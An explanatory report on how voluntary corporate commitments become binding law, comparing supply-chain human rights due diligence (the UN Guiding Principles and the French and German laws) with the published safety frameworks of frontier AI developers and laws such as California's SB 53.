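# How voluntary corporate commitments become binding law: supply-chain due diligence and frontier AI safety pledges

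## What does it mean for a voluntary commitment to become binding law?

Companies often publicly promise to do more than the law requires. For example, a clothing brand might pledge to buy only from safe factories, or an AI company might pledge to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. These promises are voluntary commitments, and no authority can enforce them as such. Some voluntary standards later gain legal force, in whole or in part, a process lawyers call hardening.

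One long-running case is human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting harm to people from its operations and business relationships. It began as a voluntary standard in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). France made it a legal duty in 2017, Germany followed in 2021, and the European Union adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) in 2024. In 2026 the EU narrowed the CSDDD through another directive, Omnibus I, before the duty had applied to any company. The safety pledges of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are much newer, and parts of them are already law.

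### Soft law and its degrees

Soft law is the usual name for standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations without legal force. The border between soft and hard law is less sharp than the two names suggest. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes the difference along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it.

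Each dimension can be high while the others are low. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord between the Cold War blocs, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is loosely worded, but it is binding, and courts have spent more than a century interpreting it. Abbott and colleagues treat that combination as nearly equal to full legalization. By the same reasoning, a very exact company pledge that nobody outside the company may interpret is still soft.

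A commitment hardens when it moves up any of the three scales. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound governments, but mostly in general terms. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later, and governments then added a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. Legalization can also decline, and Abbott and colleagues cite the shift from fixed to floating exchange rates as an apparent example. They do not assume that harder commitments are better, since looser arrangements can suit parties whose interests differ.

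By design, the scheme does not measure how strict a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. It can therefore class a demanding code as entirely soft law and a weak statute as entirely hard law. The scheme was also designed mainly for arrangements between states. For duties on companies, it is more practical to ask what a company must do and who can act against it if it does not.

### Four features of binding law

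The answers to those questions depend on four features. A duty to disclose requires a company to publish information, for instance about forced labour among its suppliers. A duty to act requires it to look for the problem and do something about it. Enforcement by a public authority means a regulator can investigate, give orders or impose fines. Civil liability means people the company has harmed can sue it for compensation.

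A law can have only some of these. The UK Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with high earnings to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their business and supply chains. A company can comply by declaring that it has taken no steps, so the Act imposes a duty to disclose but no duty to act (Assenza 2024, *From international 'soft' law to national law*). The Dutch child labour law of 2019 would have gone further by making companies investigate suspected cases and draw up an action plan, but it covered only that one problem. The French, German and Norwegian laws impose a duty to act on human rights risks in general.

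These general laws carry different consequences for a breach. Germany's came with administrative penalties. Norwegian authorities fined the retailer Varner about €38,500 in September 2024, and Varner appealed. Chow writes in *From Ruggie to Resilience*, an investor's history of the Guiding Principles, that neither country's law creates civil liability. Chow regards France's law as the only one of these national regimes that lets a private claimant sue a company for a remedy.

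Even a law with all four features may achieve little if it covers very few companies or never takes effect. The Dutch act never entered into force, and the Netherlands is set to revoke it.

### From the UN Norms to the Guiding Principles

The standard behind these statutes grew out of a failed UN attempt to impose human rights obligations directly on companies. A body of UN human rights experts approved draft Norms for this purpose in 2003, but business groups opposed them. Chow notes that most governments also had strong reservations, because international law traditionally applies to states. The UN abandoned the Norms in 2005, and that same year the Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, as his special representative on business and human rights.

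Ruggie's framework left binding obligations with states, where international law already placed them. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, while companies have a "responsibility to respect" human rights that rests on social expectation. The framework also covers victims' access to remedy. The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the resulting Guiding Principles on 16 June 2011.

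The United Nations text expressly creates no new obligations in international law, and it leaves corporate liability to national law. But in the commentary, Ruggie advised governments to consider "a smart mix of measures", including mandatory ones, and to require due diligence, where appropriate, from companies that they own or support with export credit. Ten years later, the UN's working group on the subject endorsed mandatory due diligence as part of that mix. Legislators could therefore present a binding duty as a way of carrying out the UN standard.

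In the meantime, enforcement was weak. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote the standard into its guidelines for multinational companies in 2011. Each of the 52 jurisdictions that adhere to those guidelines must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints against companies. These offices can mediate and publish findings, but they cannot fine a company or compel it to take part.

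In a 2020 benchmark that Assenza cites, almost half of 229 companies scored no points on human rights due diligence. The UN working group found that many of the companies that did try looked for risks to the business instead of risks to people, and failed to look past their direct suppliers. These findings became a main argument for legislation. They are good evidence that companies left much undone under the voluntary standard, but they cannot show that a statute would do better.

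### Due diligence, step by step

Suppose a clothing brand buys shirts from a factory whose upper floors carry more weight than the columns can support. The OECD (2017) published guidance for the clothing industry, partly in response to the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh. Together with the Guiding Principles, this guidance describes fairly exactly what the brand should do.

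The brand's most senior management first approves a public policy on what the brand expects of itself and its suppliers. The brand then looks for harm. A brand with a thousand suppliers cannot examine them all with equal care, so it may begin where the risk is most significant, such as in multi-storey factories in a country with poor building inspection. A government certificate is not enough there, and the brand should make sure that a qualified structural engineer has assessed the building. The assessors should also ask workers whether they can refuse dangerous work, and interview them somewhere they feel safe to answer honestly. In this case the engineer reports the overloaded columns.

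How the brand should respond depends on its connection to the danger. Ruggie distinguished between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. Here, the factory owner causes the harm. A brand that only buys the shirts is directly linked to it and should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the owner does. If the brand has pushed prices so low that the owner cannot afford repairs, it has arguably contributed to the harm. It must then also change its buying practices, and it shares responsibility for remedying any injury.

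Because the danger is immediate, the brand makes sure nobody produces its orders in the building until the factory has made it safe. The factory draws up a corrective action plan with deadlines and a budget, with advice from an expert, and the site's senior managers sign it. The OECD encourages the brand to help finance the plan, for example through a loan or a joint investment, and advises it to pay prices that allow for decent working conditions. If the owner still refuses after warnings, or if nobody can finance the repairs, the brand considers leaving, but it should first weigh how leaving would affect the workers.

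An independent engineer later checks that the repairs happened on time, and workers take part in the monitoring. The brand reports on this in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate. If a floor has already given way, the injured are owed a remedy, usually compensation for medical costs, lost income and lasting disability. The process continues for as long as the brand is in business, because risks change.

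Neither the Guiding Principles nor the OECD guidance makes any of this compulsory. Each of the four features would change the brand's position differently. A duty to disclose would require it to publish what it does about factory safety, but wouldn't require it to do anything more. A duty to act would require it to look for the danger and respond to it. A public authority could penalise it for failing to look, even if the building never fell. Civil liability would give injured workers a claim against the brand as well as any claim against the factory owner.

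### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the AI evaluation organisation that introduced the idea.

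Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. The dangers they most often cover are cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons. All twelve companies describe measures against misuse of a model after release, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The frameworks also cover, in varying detail, how thoroughly and how often the company tests its models, who oversees compliance and how the company revises the document.

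OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such systems given only a general aim.

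On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra worked as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

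The sequence resembles the brand's dealings with the factory, in that the developer looks for the danger, responds in proportion, keeps checking and tells the public. But the UN endorsed one standard for all companies, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework, judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the company's first notice about Astra, announced that OpenAI would revise its framework too. Revision can be sensible in a field that moves this fast. Still, on the three scales of Abbott and colleagues, a pledge that its own author interprets and may rewrite ranks low on obligation and delegation, however exact its thresholds are.

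Legislators have begun to make voluntary AI safety frameworks binding. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which gives the company's own text legal force.

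### Timeline

The French law came six years after the UN endorsed the Guiding Principles, and California's statute came two years after Anthropic's first framework.

| Date | Supply chains | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | UN experts approve the draft Norms | |
| 2005 | The UN abandons the Norms; Ruggie's mandate begins | |
| June 2011 | The Human Rights Council endorses the Guiding Principles | |
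| 2017 | France passes the first general due diligence law | |
| 2021 | Germany and Norway pass their laws | |
| January 2023 | The German law takes effect | |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework |
| May 2024 | The EU adopts the CSDDD | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul |
| September 2025 | | California enacts Senate Bill 53 |
| March 2026 | Omnibus I enters into force and narrows the CSDDD | |
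| September 2026 | | OpenAI places a model at its Critical threshold for the first time |

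## How did France come to pass the first general due diligence law?

The Rana Plaza collapse in Bangladesh killed 1,134 people in April 2013, and labels of French brands lay in the rubble. Four years later, France became the first country to require large companies to look for serious harm throughout their supply chains and try to prevent it, and to make them liable if they didn't. Campaigners had drafted a bill before the collapse, although some people call the law the Rana Plaza law. For most of the four years between the collapse and the law, the French government did not want one.

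### The campaign before and after the collapse

The idea came from a handful of young women at French campaign groups who had worked together since 2004. Evans (2019) traced their campaign in *Overcoming the Global Despondency Trap*, using press records, parliamentary debates and interviews with 148 people across Europe. The groups included Sherpa, which litigates economic crimes, the Catholic development charity CCFD-Terre Solidaire, Amnesty International France, Friends of the Earth France and a collective on working conditions in the clothing trade. The campaigners wanted to overcome a basic rule of company law, that a parent company and its subsidiary are separate legal persons. Because of this separation, people harmed by a subsidiary, or by a supplier, usually have no claim against the parent.

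By 2012 the groups had a draft bill, which they presented as a way of carrying out the UN Guiding Principles. They wrote to every candidate in that year's elections. François Hollande, the Socialist who won the presidency, pledged support, as did more than 70 of the deputies elected to the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament.

Three deputies championed the cause: the Socialists Dominique Potier and Philippe Noguès, and Danielle Auroi, a Green who chaired the European affairs committee. In *La loi sur le devoir de vigilance*, Potier (2019) describes the "parliamentary circle" they ran with campaign groups, trade unions and academics. Volunteers from the campaign groups lobbied deputies in their constituencies. The unions, which had long-standing ties to the Socialist Party, arranged meetings with ministers. Legal scholars worked out how a French statute could deal with harm done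 abroad.

The Rana Plaza collapse drew public attention to the campaign. Earlier petitions on the subject had attracted little support, and the groups' communications teams had warned against criticising multinationals too sharply. After the collapse, even conservative newspapers connected the deaths to gaps in the law. About 300 people came to a meeting in parliament with a lawyer from Dhaka, and the groups' joint petition eventually gathered 183,000 signatures.

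Still, the government at first relied on voluntary measures. The trade minister, Nicole Bricq, asked France's National Contact Point for the OECD guidelines what companies should do. It recommended due diligence, independent audits and using fewer suppliers, and Bricq endorsed all three. Evans remarks that the matter could have ended there.

To get further, campaigners had to show that existing law could not deal with such cases. Sherpa sued the construction company Vinci and the cement maker Lafarge while parliament was debating the bill. Two Sherpa staff members, writing in *10 years on from Rana Plaza* (Cambridge University Press), say the lawsuits were meant to reveal the harm multinationals cause, and that they exposed how inadequate the law was.

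Other complaints helped the campaign because they failed. In January 2015, as a committee was discussing the bill, the authorities dropped two complaints by human rights groups. One accused a company linked to Rana Plaza of falling short of its own ethical commitments. The other alleged forced labour and child labour in Chinese factories. Auroi cited both decisions in a committee report for the Assemblée nationale as a reason to legislate. The decisions did not prove that the law had a gap, since a complaint can also be dropped because the evidence is weak, but they gave deputies recent examples of people who had sought justice in France without success.

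### The employers and the economy ministry

AFEP, which represents the largest French companies, and Medef, the main employers' federation, led the opposition. They argued that the bill was vague, would hold companies responsible for the acts of others, and would burden French firms but not their foreign competitors. Medef added that small firms would suffer too, because large customers would pass the new obligations down to them. The associations had easy access to ministers. AFEP's president wrote to Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister: "Dear Emmanuel, This text is just unreasonable." According to Evans's informants, Prime Minister Manuel Valls privately assured business leaders that the bill would not pass.

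The economy ministry had sided with employers early on. Bredoux and Magnaudeix (2014) reported in *Le «devoir de vigilance» des multinationales risque d'être enterré* that in February 2014 the ministry opposed some deputies' attempt to write stronger duties for large companies into a development aid bill. The ministry later drew up a counter-proposal to the vigilance bill, on advice from AFEP and Medef. Potier recalls that everyone in government found the idea brilliant, but that it was never the right place or time.

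The employers' best argument was that only a European rule would make sense, since companies compete across borders. Potier accepts that Europe is the right scale for regulating trade, but thinks the argument was mostly an excuse for doing nothing. He thinks the quickest way to get the EU to act was for one country to pass a law first.

The first bills, from November 2013 and February 2014, were much harsher than the eventual law. They presumed a parent company civilly and criminally liable for damage done by its subsidiaries and subcontractors unless it could show it was not responsible, according to ritimo's *Analyse de la loi en termes juridiques*. In January 2015 the Greens forced a debate in a parliamentary slot reserved for their group. The law committee rejected the bill. In *Les lobbys du CAC40 règnent à l'assemblée* (2015), the trade union federation Solidaires blamed the rejection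 on lobbying by big companies.

Potier and his allies then agreed to send their own bill back to committee, on condition that the Socialist group wrote a new version in dialogue with the government. The new bill, tabled that February, dropped criminal liability and required claimants to prove fault. It covered only large companies and relied mainly on a published plan for preventing harm. The government also blocked Sherpa's proposal to make it easier for judges to obtain evidence held by companies. These concessions made it harder for victims to win a case, but they gave the bill a majority, and the Assembly approved it on 30 March 2015.

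### Getting past the Senate

The Senate, where the right had a majority, rejected the bill in November 2015. Under the French constitution, the Assembly can overrule the Senate only if the government asks it for a final vote, so the deputies needed the government's cooperation. Shortly before Christmas, Potier got 164 members of parliament to sign a request, in under two days, that President Hollande let them vote on the law. "That makes a lot of people," Hollande wrote at the bottom of the list. The Assembly approved the bill again in March 2016.

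The Senate was slow to take up the bill for a second reading. In August Macron resigned to prepare his presidential run. His successor, Michel Sapin, backed the bill, and the government placed it on the Senate's agenda. In October the senators passed a version without the article on civil liability, and a joint committee of the two houses failed to agree. Meanwhile, experts from the campaign groups and the ministries negotiated the final wording, sometimes through the night.

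Medef still opposed the bill in December, when its statement *Devoir de vigilance* attacked the penalties of up to €30 million and accused the government of chasing votes. The Assembly restored the bill, the Senate rejected it again, and the Assembly gave it final approval on 21 February 2017. Only two days then remained in the last session before the elections, according to an official review of the law, *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi du 27 mars 2017* (Dubost and Potier, 2022).

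### What the law requires

The French Parliament's *Loi no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017) covers any company that, at the end of two consecutive financial years, has at least 5,000 employees together with its French subsidiaries, or at least 10,000 counting foreign subsidiaries as well. A subsidiary above the threshold doesn't need its own plan if its parent's plan covers it.

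ETI, a British ethical trade alliance, cited an early estimate that the law covered about 150 companies, compared with more than 13,000 under the UK's Modern Slavery Act. The exact number was uncertain because the state published no list, and almost three years after the vote Potier still could not obtain one. Some of the French brands whose clothes were found in the rubble of Rana Plaza are too small for the law to cover.

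Each company within the threshold must draw up a vigilance plan, publish it and put it into effect. The plan has five elements:

1. a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers;
3. suitable action to reduce risks and prevent serious harm;
4. a system for receiving warnings, set up in consultation with the company's trade unions;
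5. a way of monitoring the measures and judging whether they work.

The plan must address serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, to people's health and safety, and to the environment. It extends to every company the parent controls, and to subcontractors and suppliers with which there is an "established commercial relationship". *The French Law on Duty of Care* (Cossart, Chaplier and Beau de Lomenie) explains that French law understands this as stable, regular business of a certain volume that both sides can reasonably expect to last, with or without a contract. A supplier that fills a single order is therefore probably outside the plan.

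Suppose a company's plan lists fire as a risk at its suppliers' factories but provides for no inspections. A trade union can send the company a formal notice to comply. If the company has not complied after three months, the union or anyone else with a legal interest in the matter can ask a court to order it to, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The court can also impose a periodic penalty that grows for as long as the company disobeys.

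If a fire does kill workers, their families can sue the company under the ordinary French rules on fault. The company owes only reasonable effort, so the fire alone does not make it liable. The families must prove that it breached this duty, that they suffered harm, and that proper vigilance would have prevented that harm. The last point is likely to be the hardest to prove, because they would have to show what an inspection would have found and what the factory owner would then have done. Campaign groups have since brought cases of both kinds, though the law's effect on companies' behaviour is harder to establish.

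### Why the Constitutional Council struck out the fines

The bill that parliament adopted also let judges fine a company up to €10 million for breaching its duties, and up to €30 million if the breach led to harm. Before the law could take effect, 120 right-wing legislators referred it to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down provisions that breach the constitution. Supporters feared the Council would strike down the law, because its recent rulings had favoured business. In Germanwatch's *Joint statement in support of the French corporate duty of vigilance law* (2017), 75 organisations and academics from 16 countries asked the Council to uphold the law.

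On 23 March 2017 the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the fines and kept nearly everything else. The dossier for its *Décision n° 2018-754 QPC* (2018) reproduces the reasoning on the fines. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which is part of the French constitution, allows the state to punish only under a law that defines the offence beforehand. The Council applies this principle to any sanction meant as punishment, whatever parliament calls it. Parliament was free to create a new civil duty, but once it attached a punitive fine, it had to define that duty clearly and precisely.

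The Constitutional Council found that Parliament had not defined the duty clearly enough to fine companies for breaching it. The law called for "reasonable" measures and "suitable" action without defining either term. The duty covered all human rights and fundamental freedoms, and extended to every regular supplier regardless of size, business or location. Parliament also did not specify whether a company would pay one fine or a separate fine for each breach.

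The Council upheld civil liability despite the same objections about vagueness. Cossart and colleagues explain that French law already has a very broad general rule that people must repair the harm they cause by their fault, so the Council accepted a broad duty as a basis for compensation. It also rejected the claim that the law made companies answer for the acts of others, and held that requiring companies to publish a plan did not violate the freedom to do business.

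The ruling exposed a difficulty in turning the UN standard into law. The Guiding Principles cover every human right and every kind of company, so they have to leave much to judgment. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the French law sharply raised obligation, by binding companies, and delegation, by letting courts interpret the duty, but it raised precision much less. The duty was precise enough to support court orders and compensation but not fines, which require a legislature to specify more exactly what companies must do.

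Campaigners disagreed about how much they had lost. LDH's *Devoir de vigilance* (2017), published the day after the ruling, called the result a historic step. Solidaires (2017) objected that the Council had removed every effective sanction and left the law even more harmless than before. Solidaires overlooked the periodic penalties and damages claims, but both depend on someone having the money and patience to go to court.

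| Feature | The French law after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Yes. Companies must publish the plan and a report on how they carry it out. |
| Duty to act | Yes. Companies must take reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm. |
| Enforcement by a public authority | No. There is no regulator and no fine, and courts act only when someone brings a case. |
| Civil liability | Yes, but claimants must prove fault, harm and the link between them. |

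In 2022 Dubost and Potier recommended adding an administrative authority to monitor compliance, while keeping the right to sue. Companies were wary, and some campaign groups and academics also had doubts. A 2021 law had already allowed public bodies to exclude companies from tenders for failing to draw up a plan.

### Why France and not its neighbours?

Evans attributes the law to an enabling environment, activism and luck. The environment included growing international support for due diligence, public outrage over Rana Plaza, a political culture that distrusts multinationals and expects the state to step in, and a centre-left government. Evans argues that these conditions mattered because they made the campaign look winnable. One campaigner said, "You don't fight four years without being hopeful!" In what Evans calls a despondency trap, activists elsewhere who had never seen such a law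 assumed that none could pass and put their effort into voluntary schemes.

Two of the four conditions cannot explain why France differed, because Britain, Germany and the Netherlands shared them. Governments had endorsed the Guiding Principles unanimously, and Rana Plaza was front-page news across Europe. Yet Germany and the Netherlands relied on voluntary partnerships with industry, and Britain relied on a reporting law.

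Political culture is a better explanation. Just before the collapse, 65% of French respondents in a European survey saw globalisation as a threat, compared with 37% in Britain, 36% in Germany and 25% in the Netherlands. France had also required companies to report on social matters since 1977, long before its neighbours did. But Italians were even more sceptical of globalisation than the French, and Italy passed no such law. Evans did no interviews in Italy and so cannot explain why.

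A centre-left government was not enough to produce a law either. The Democratic Party led Italy's governments from 2013 to 2018, and Social Democrats led Sweden's from 2014. A Finnish activist told Evans that in the early 2010s even the Social Democrats who ran the key ministries had thought a law unrealistic. The French Socialists were not very keen either, but they differed from these parties in that Hollande and dozens of deputies had promised the law in writing, and a few of those deputies kept pushing for it.

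Sustained activism is harder to test, because almost nobody outside France tried it. The exception was Switzerland, where campaigners began in 2012 under a centre-right government. They asked for less than the French did. Swiss companies would be liable for firms they controlled, but not for all their suppliers. The campaigners could also bypass the government by collecting 100,000 signatures for a referendum. In November 2020, a narrow majority of voters backed the proposal, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. The Swiss case suggests that a determined campaign can come close to succeeding without allies in government. It is weak evidence about whether a campaign like the French one would have succeeded in Germany or the Netherlands.

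The luck Evans describes is mainly Sapin's arrival. The timing supports this, since the government put the bill before the Senate soon after he took over. Delalieux (2020), in *La loi sur le devoir de vigilance des sociétés multinationales*, also gives luck a large role and warns against giving the campaigners too much credit. But Sapin had a political reason to help. Left-wing Socialist deputies were furious about a pro-business labour law that the government had pushed through that summer, and the vigilance bill was something to offer them. The vacancy was lucky, but the bill was ready for the new minister to use only because Potier and the campaign groups had kept it alive, with 164 signatures behind it.

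With only one success to study, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Most of Evans's evidence on motives also comes from people recalling a campaign they had won or lost, and winners tend to remember being hopeful. The French law's effect on other countries is easier to see. By 2019, Evans counted campaigns or parliamentary motions for similar laws in 13 European countries. "The French law showed it was possible," a Dutch campaigner said. Employers elsewhere could no longer argue, as Medef had, that no other European country had passed such a law.

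## How did a missed voluntary target lead to Germany's law?

On 21 December 2016, two months before France's final vote, the German cabinet adopted a National Action Plan for carrying out the UN Guiding Principles. The government set a target for at least half of the companies based in Germany with more than 500 employees to have made human rights due diligence part of their business by 2020, but the plan placed no legal duty on companies. Companies missed the target by a wide margin, and in June 2021 the German parliament passed a binding law.

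The missed target led to Germany's law through a legislative trigger, a government's advance promise to legislate if companies miss a measured voluntary target by a set date.

### The promise to legislate

In the action plan, the government committed only to considering further steps, possibly including legislation, if too few companies complied. The conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) went further in their coalition agreement of March 2018. The Federal Foreign Office's *Monitoring of the status of implementation of the human rights due diligence* (2020), the final report on the target, quotes their promise that if a review in 2020 found voluntary action insufficient, "we will introduce appropriate legislation at the national level". The parties also agreed to push for an EU-wide rule.

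The parties did not repeat the 50% figure in the coalition agreement or define what an "appropriate" law would contain. No one could have enforced the promise in court either, since a coalition agreement is a political bargain. But the action plan already had a number and a date, and a government survey would measure the result. Anyone in government who wanted to get out of the promise would have to dispute the survey.

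### How the government measured compliance

The Foreign Office hired a consortium led by the auditing firm Ernst & Young. A committee of ten ministries had to approve the method and every report by consensus, so each ministry had a veto. In 2018 the consortium interviewed 30 companies and nine representatives of business, unions and campaign groups, and used the answers to develop an online questionnaire. The consortium then surveyed random samples of companies in 2019 and 2020. Only the 2020 survey counted towards the target.

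To pass, a company needed all five core elements of due diligence in the action plan:

1. a policy statement on human rights;
2. a procedure for identifying actual and potential harm;
3. measures to prevent harm, and a review of whether they work;
4. reporting;
5. a complaints procedure.

A company that fell short on a question could still pass if it gave a good reason, an arrangement known as "comply or explain". The ministry's German report on the 2020 survey, Auswärtiges Amt's *Monitoring des Umsetzungsstandes* (2020), gives examples. Reviewers could accept that a service company had examined only its direct suppliers if it showed that suppliers further back hardly mattered to its business. They did not accept a general complaint about lack of resources as a reason for taking no measures.

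The reviewers looked for contradictions within each company's answers, and between the answers and public information such as media reports. If a contradiction could change the company's grade, they contacted the company, unless it had refused further contact. A second reviewer, from a different firm in the consortium, then checked the result. The ministries kept the marking scheme secret until the surveys were over, so that companies could not tailor their answers to it. But nobody visited the companies or inspected their procedures, so a company that described a weak system well could pass. The reviewers were less likely to fail a company wrongly, because companies had little reason to hide good practice.

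Taking part was voluntary. In 2020 the consortium contacted 2,254 of the 7,396 companies covered by the target, and 455 answered. Large companies were more likely to answer than smaller ones, so the consortium gave the smaller ones' answers more weight. It calculated the weights in four statistically defensible ways and therefore published its results as ranges.

Companies already interested in human rights were also more likely to answer, and weighting could not fully correct for this. The consortium searched for public human rights statements from companies in the sample and found them much more often among those that answered. It concluded that the true pass rate might be lower than its published range, but not higher.

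The missing answers are unlikely to have changed the outcome. If 15% of the companies that answered passed, then by a rough calculation about 59% of those that didn't answer would have had to pass for the whole sample to reach half. That is almost four times the rate among the companies that answered, which seemed more committed to begin with.

### Why so few companies passed

Between 12.8% and 16.5% of companies passed in 2020. The Federal Foreign Office had reported 17 to 19% for the 2019 survey, which drew 465 responses. The final report attributes the drop mainly to better weighting data and does not conclude that companies' practices got worse.

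Only 20.2 to 24.0% of companies had an adequate procedure for identifying harm, and 20.8 to 25.1% had adequate measures against it. For the other three elements, the rates were between 38% and 63%.

Requiring all five lowers the total, because a company fails if it lacks any one of them. The total can never be higher than the lowest single rate. How far below that it falls depends on whether the same companies pass each element. The midpoints of the five ranges are about 42%, 22%, 23%, 61% and 57%. If passing one element made a company no more likely to pass another, the share passing all five would be:

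0.42 × 0.22 × 0.23 × 0.61 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

The hardest element to pass was having an adequate procedure for identifying harm, which 22% of companies had. About 15% of companies passed every element, so roughly two-thirds of those with an adequate procedure also passed everything else.

So the all-five rule lowered the score, but it did not cause companies to miss the target. If the government had tested only whether companies looked for harm properly, fewer than a quarter would have passed. Around half had no human rights risk analysis at all, and some of the others examined only their own operations, not their suppliers. Forum Menschenrechte (2020), a network of German human rights groups, argued that a company that doesn't know its risks can't take suitable measures or report on them properly. The consortium partly agreed, conceding that it could judge a company's measures, reporting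 and complaints procedure only to a limited extent without a proper risk analysis to compare them with.

Companies would still have missed the target if near misses had counted. Another 10 to 12% were "on the right track", meaning they failed no more than three of the questions that counted. Fewer than 1% had a credible plan to comply by the end of the year. Even with both groups included, using the top of every range, the total is below 29%.

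Companies that had joined an industry initiative on human rights did better than average, but fewer than half of them passed. The consortium noted that joining might have led companies to practise due diligence, or that companies already practising it might have been more likely to join.

### The fight over the method

The economics ministry had tried to make the test easier before the first survey. *Verwässern* (2020), a briefing by Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, the coalition campaigning for a supply chain law, quotes government letters that the coalition obtained through freedom of information requests. The coalition was a party to the dispute, so its account of other people's motives should be read with some caution, but the letters themselves are good evidence of what the ministry wanted.

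In August 2019 the economics minister, Peter Altmaier of the CDU, wrote to the association of chambers of commerce to thank it for its help and list what his ministry had achieved. The questionnaire would have far fewer questions that counted, and companies would have more chance to explain shortcomings. The consortium would leave out incomplete questionnaires instead of counting them as failures, as it had originally planned. It would also postpone a statistical check that campaigners had demanded, on whether better companies were more likely to answer. Altmaier added that companies with firm plans for 2020 would count as having complied, but the consortium eventually listed them separately.

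The ministries' disagreement delayed the first survey by about three months. The opposition party Die Linke asked the government whether the economics ministry and the chancellery were weakening the process. In its reply, Deutscher Bundestag's *Monitoring des Nationalen Aktionsplans Wirtschaft und Menschenrechte* (2019), the government referred to an earlier answer and argued that joint decisions by ten ministries protected the report from one-sided influence. This is partly true, since no ministry could impose a method on the others. But because the ministries had to agree, a ministry reluctant to legislate could also veto the method for measuring whether a law was necessary.

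On 11 December 2019 Hubertus Heil, the SPD labour minister, and Gerd Müller, the development minister from the conservative CSU, told journalists that fewer than a fifth of companies in the first survey had passed. They announced that they would draw up the main points of a law.

The economics ministry and the business associations then turned against the method. In September the industry federation BDI had welcomed the compromise on the questionnaire. Now the ministry called some of the questions misleading, and four associations asked for extensive changes and for the second survey to run until the end of 2020. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz suspected that the associations hoped to push the debate into 2021, an election year, when it would be too late to pass a law. The action plan did run to the end of 2020, which supported the associations' request. In February the employers' confederation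 BDA threatened to stop encouraging companies to take part unless the ministries changed the method.

On 24 February 2020 the ministries agreed to go ahead with the survey, with only slight changes to the questionnaire. According to Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, Chancellor Angela Merkel had reportedly cleared the way for it and expected Heil and Müller to hold back their plans for a law in return. The two ministers cancelled a presentation they had scheduled for 10 March. Several industry associations, though not the BDA, then urged companies to answer the questionnaire.

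Campaigners had complained for two years that the survey was too lenient. That leniency later helped them, because the economics ministry had itself made the survey easier and could hardly dismiss it as unfair.

### From the missed target to a law

The Foreign Office received the first results on 14 July 2020. The broadcaster DW reported a preliminary pass rate of 22%, but the final rate was lower. According to a timeline in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany*, Heil and Müller said the promise in the coalition agreement now applied, and Merkel backed a law.

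The economics ministry kept resisting the planned law and in late August blocked a cabinet debate on it, according to Human Rights Watch's *German Economics Ministry Blocks Effective Supply Chains Law* (2020). The ministry wanted the law to cover only companies with at least 5,000 employees and to include no environmental duties or liability. The labour and development ministries wanted a broader law, and more than 100 campaign groups and unions supported them, as did some companies, including Nestlé, the coffee retailer Tchibo and the chocolate maker Ritter Sport. Companies that already pay for due diligence have a commercial reason to want their competitors to face the same duty, and several respondents to the government's survey had asked for uniform international rules.

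The cabinet adopted a bill on 3 March 2021. *Supply chain regulation made in Germany* (Mittwoch, 2021) called the bill "a watered-down compromise" that came out of a power struggle between the ministries and the business community. Parliament passed the law on 11 June, in the second-to-last week of the session, with some votes from the opposition.

In *From voluntary to mandatory corporate accountability*, Weihrauch, Carodenuto and Leipold (2023) studied policy documents and interviewed 21 key participants. They conclude that combining the target with monitoring was the decisive strategy. It gave a law legitimacy and gave campaigners and sympathetic politicians an opportunity to build broad coalitions that included some companies.

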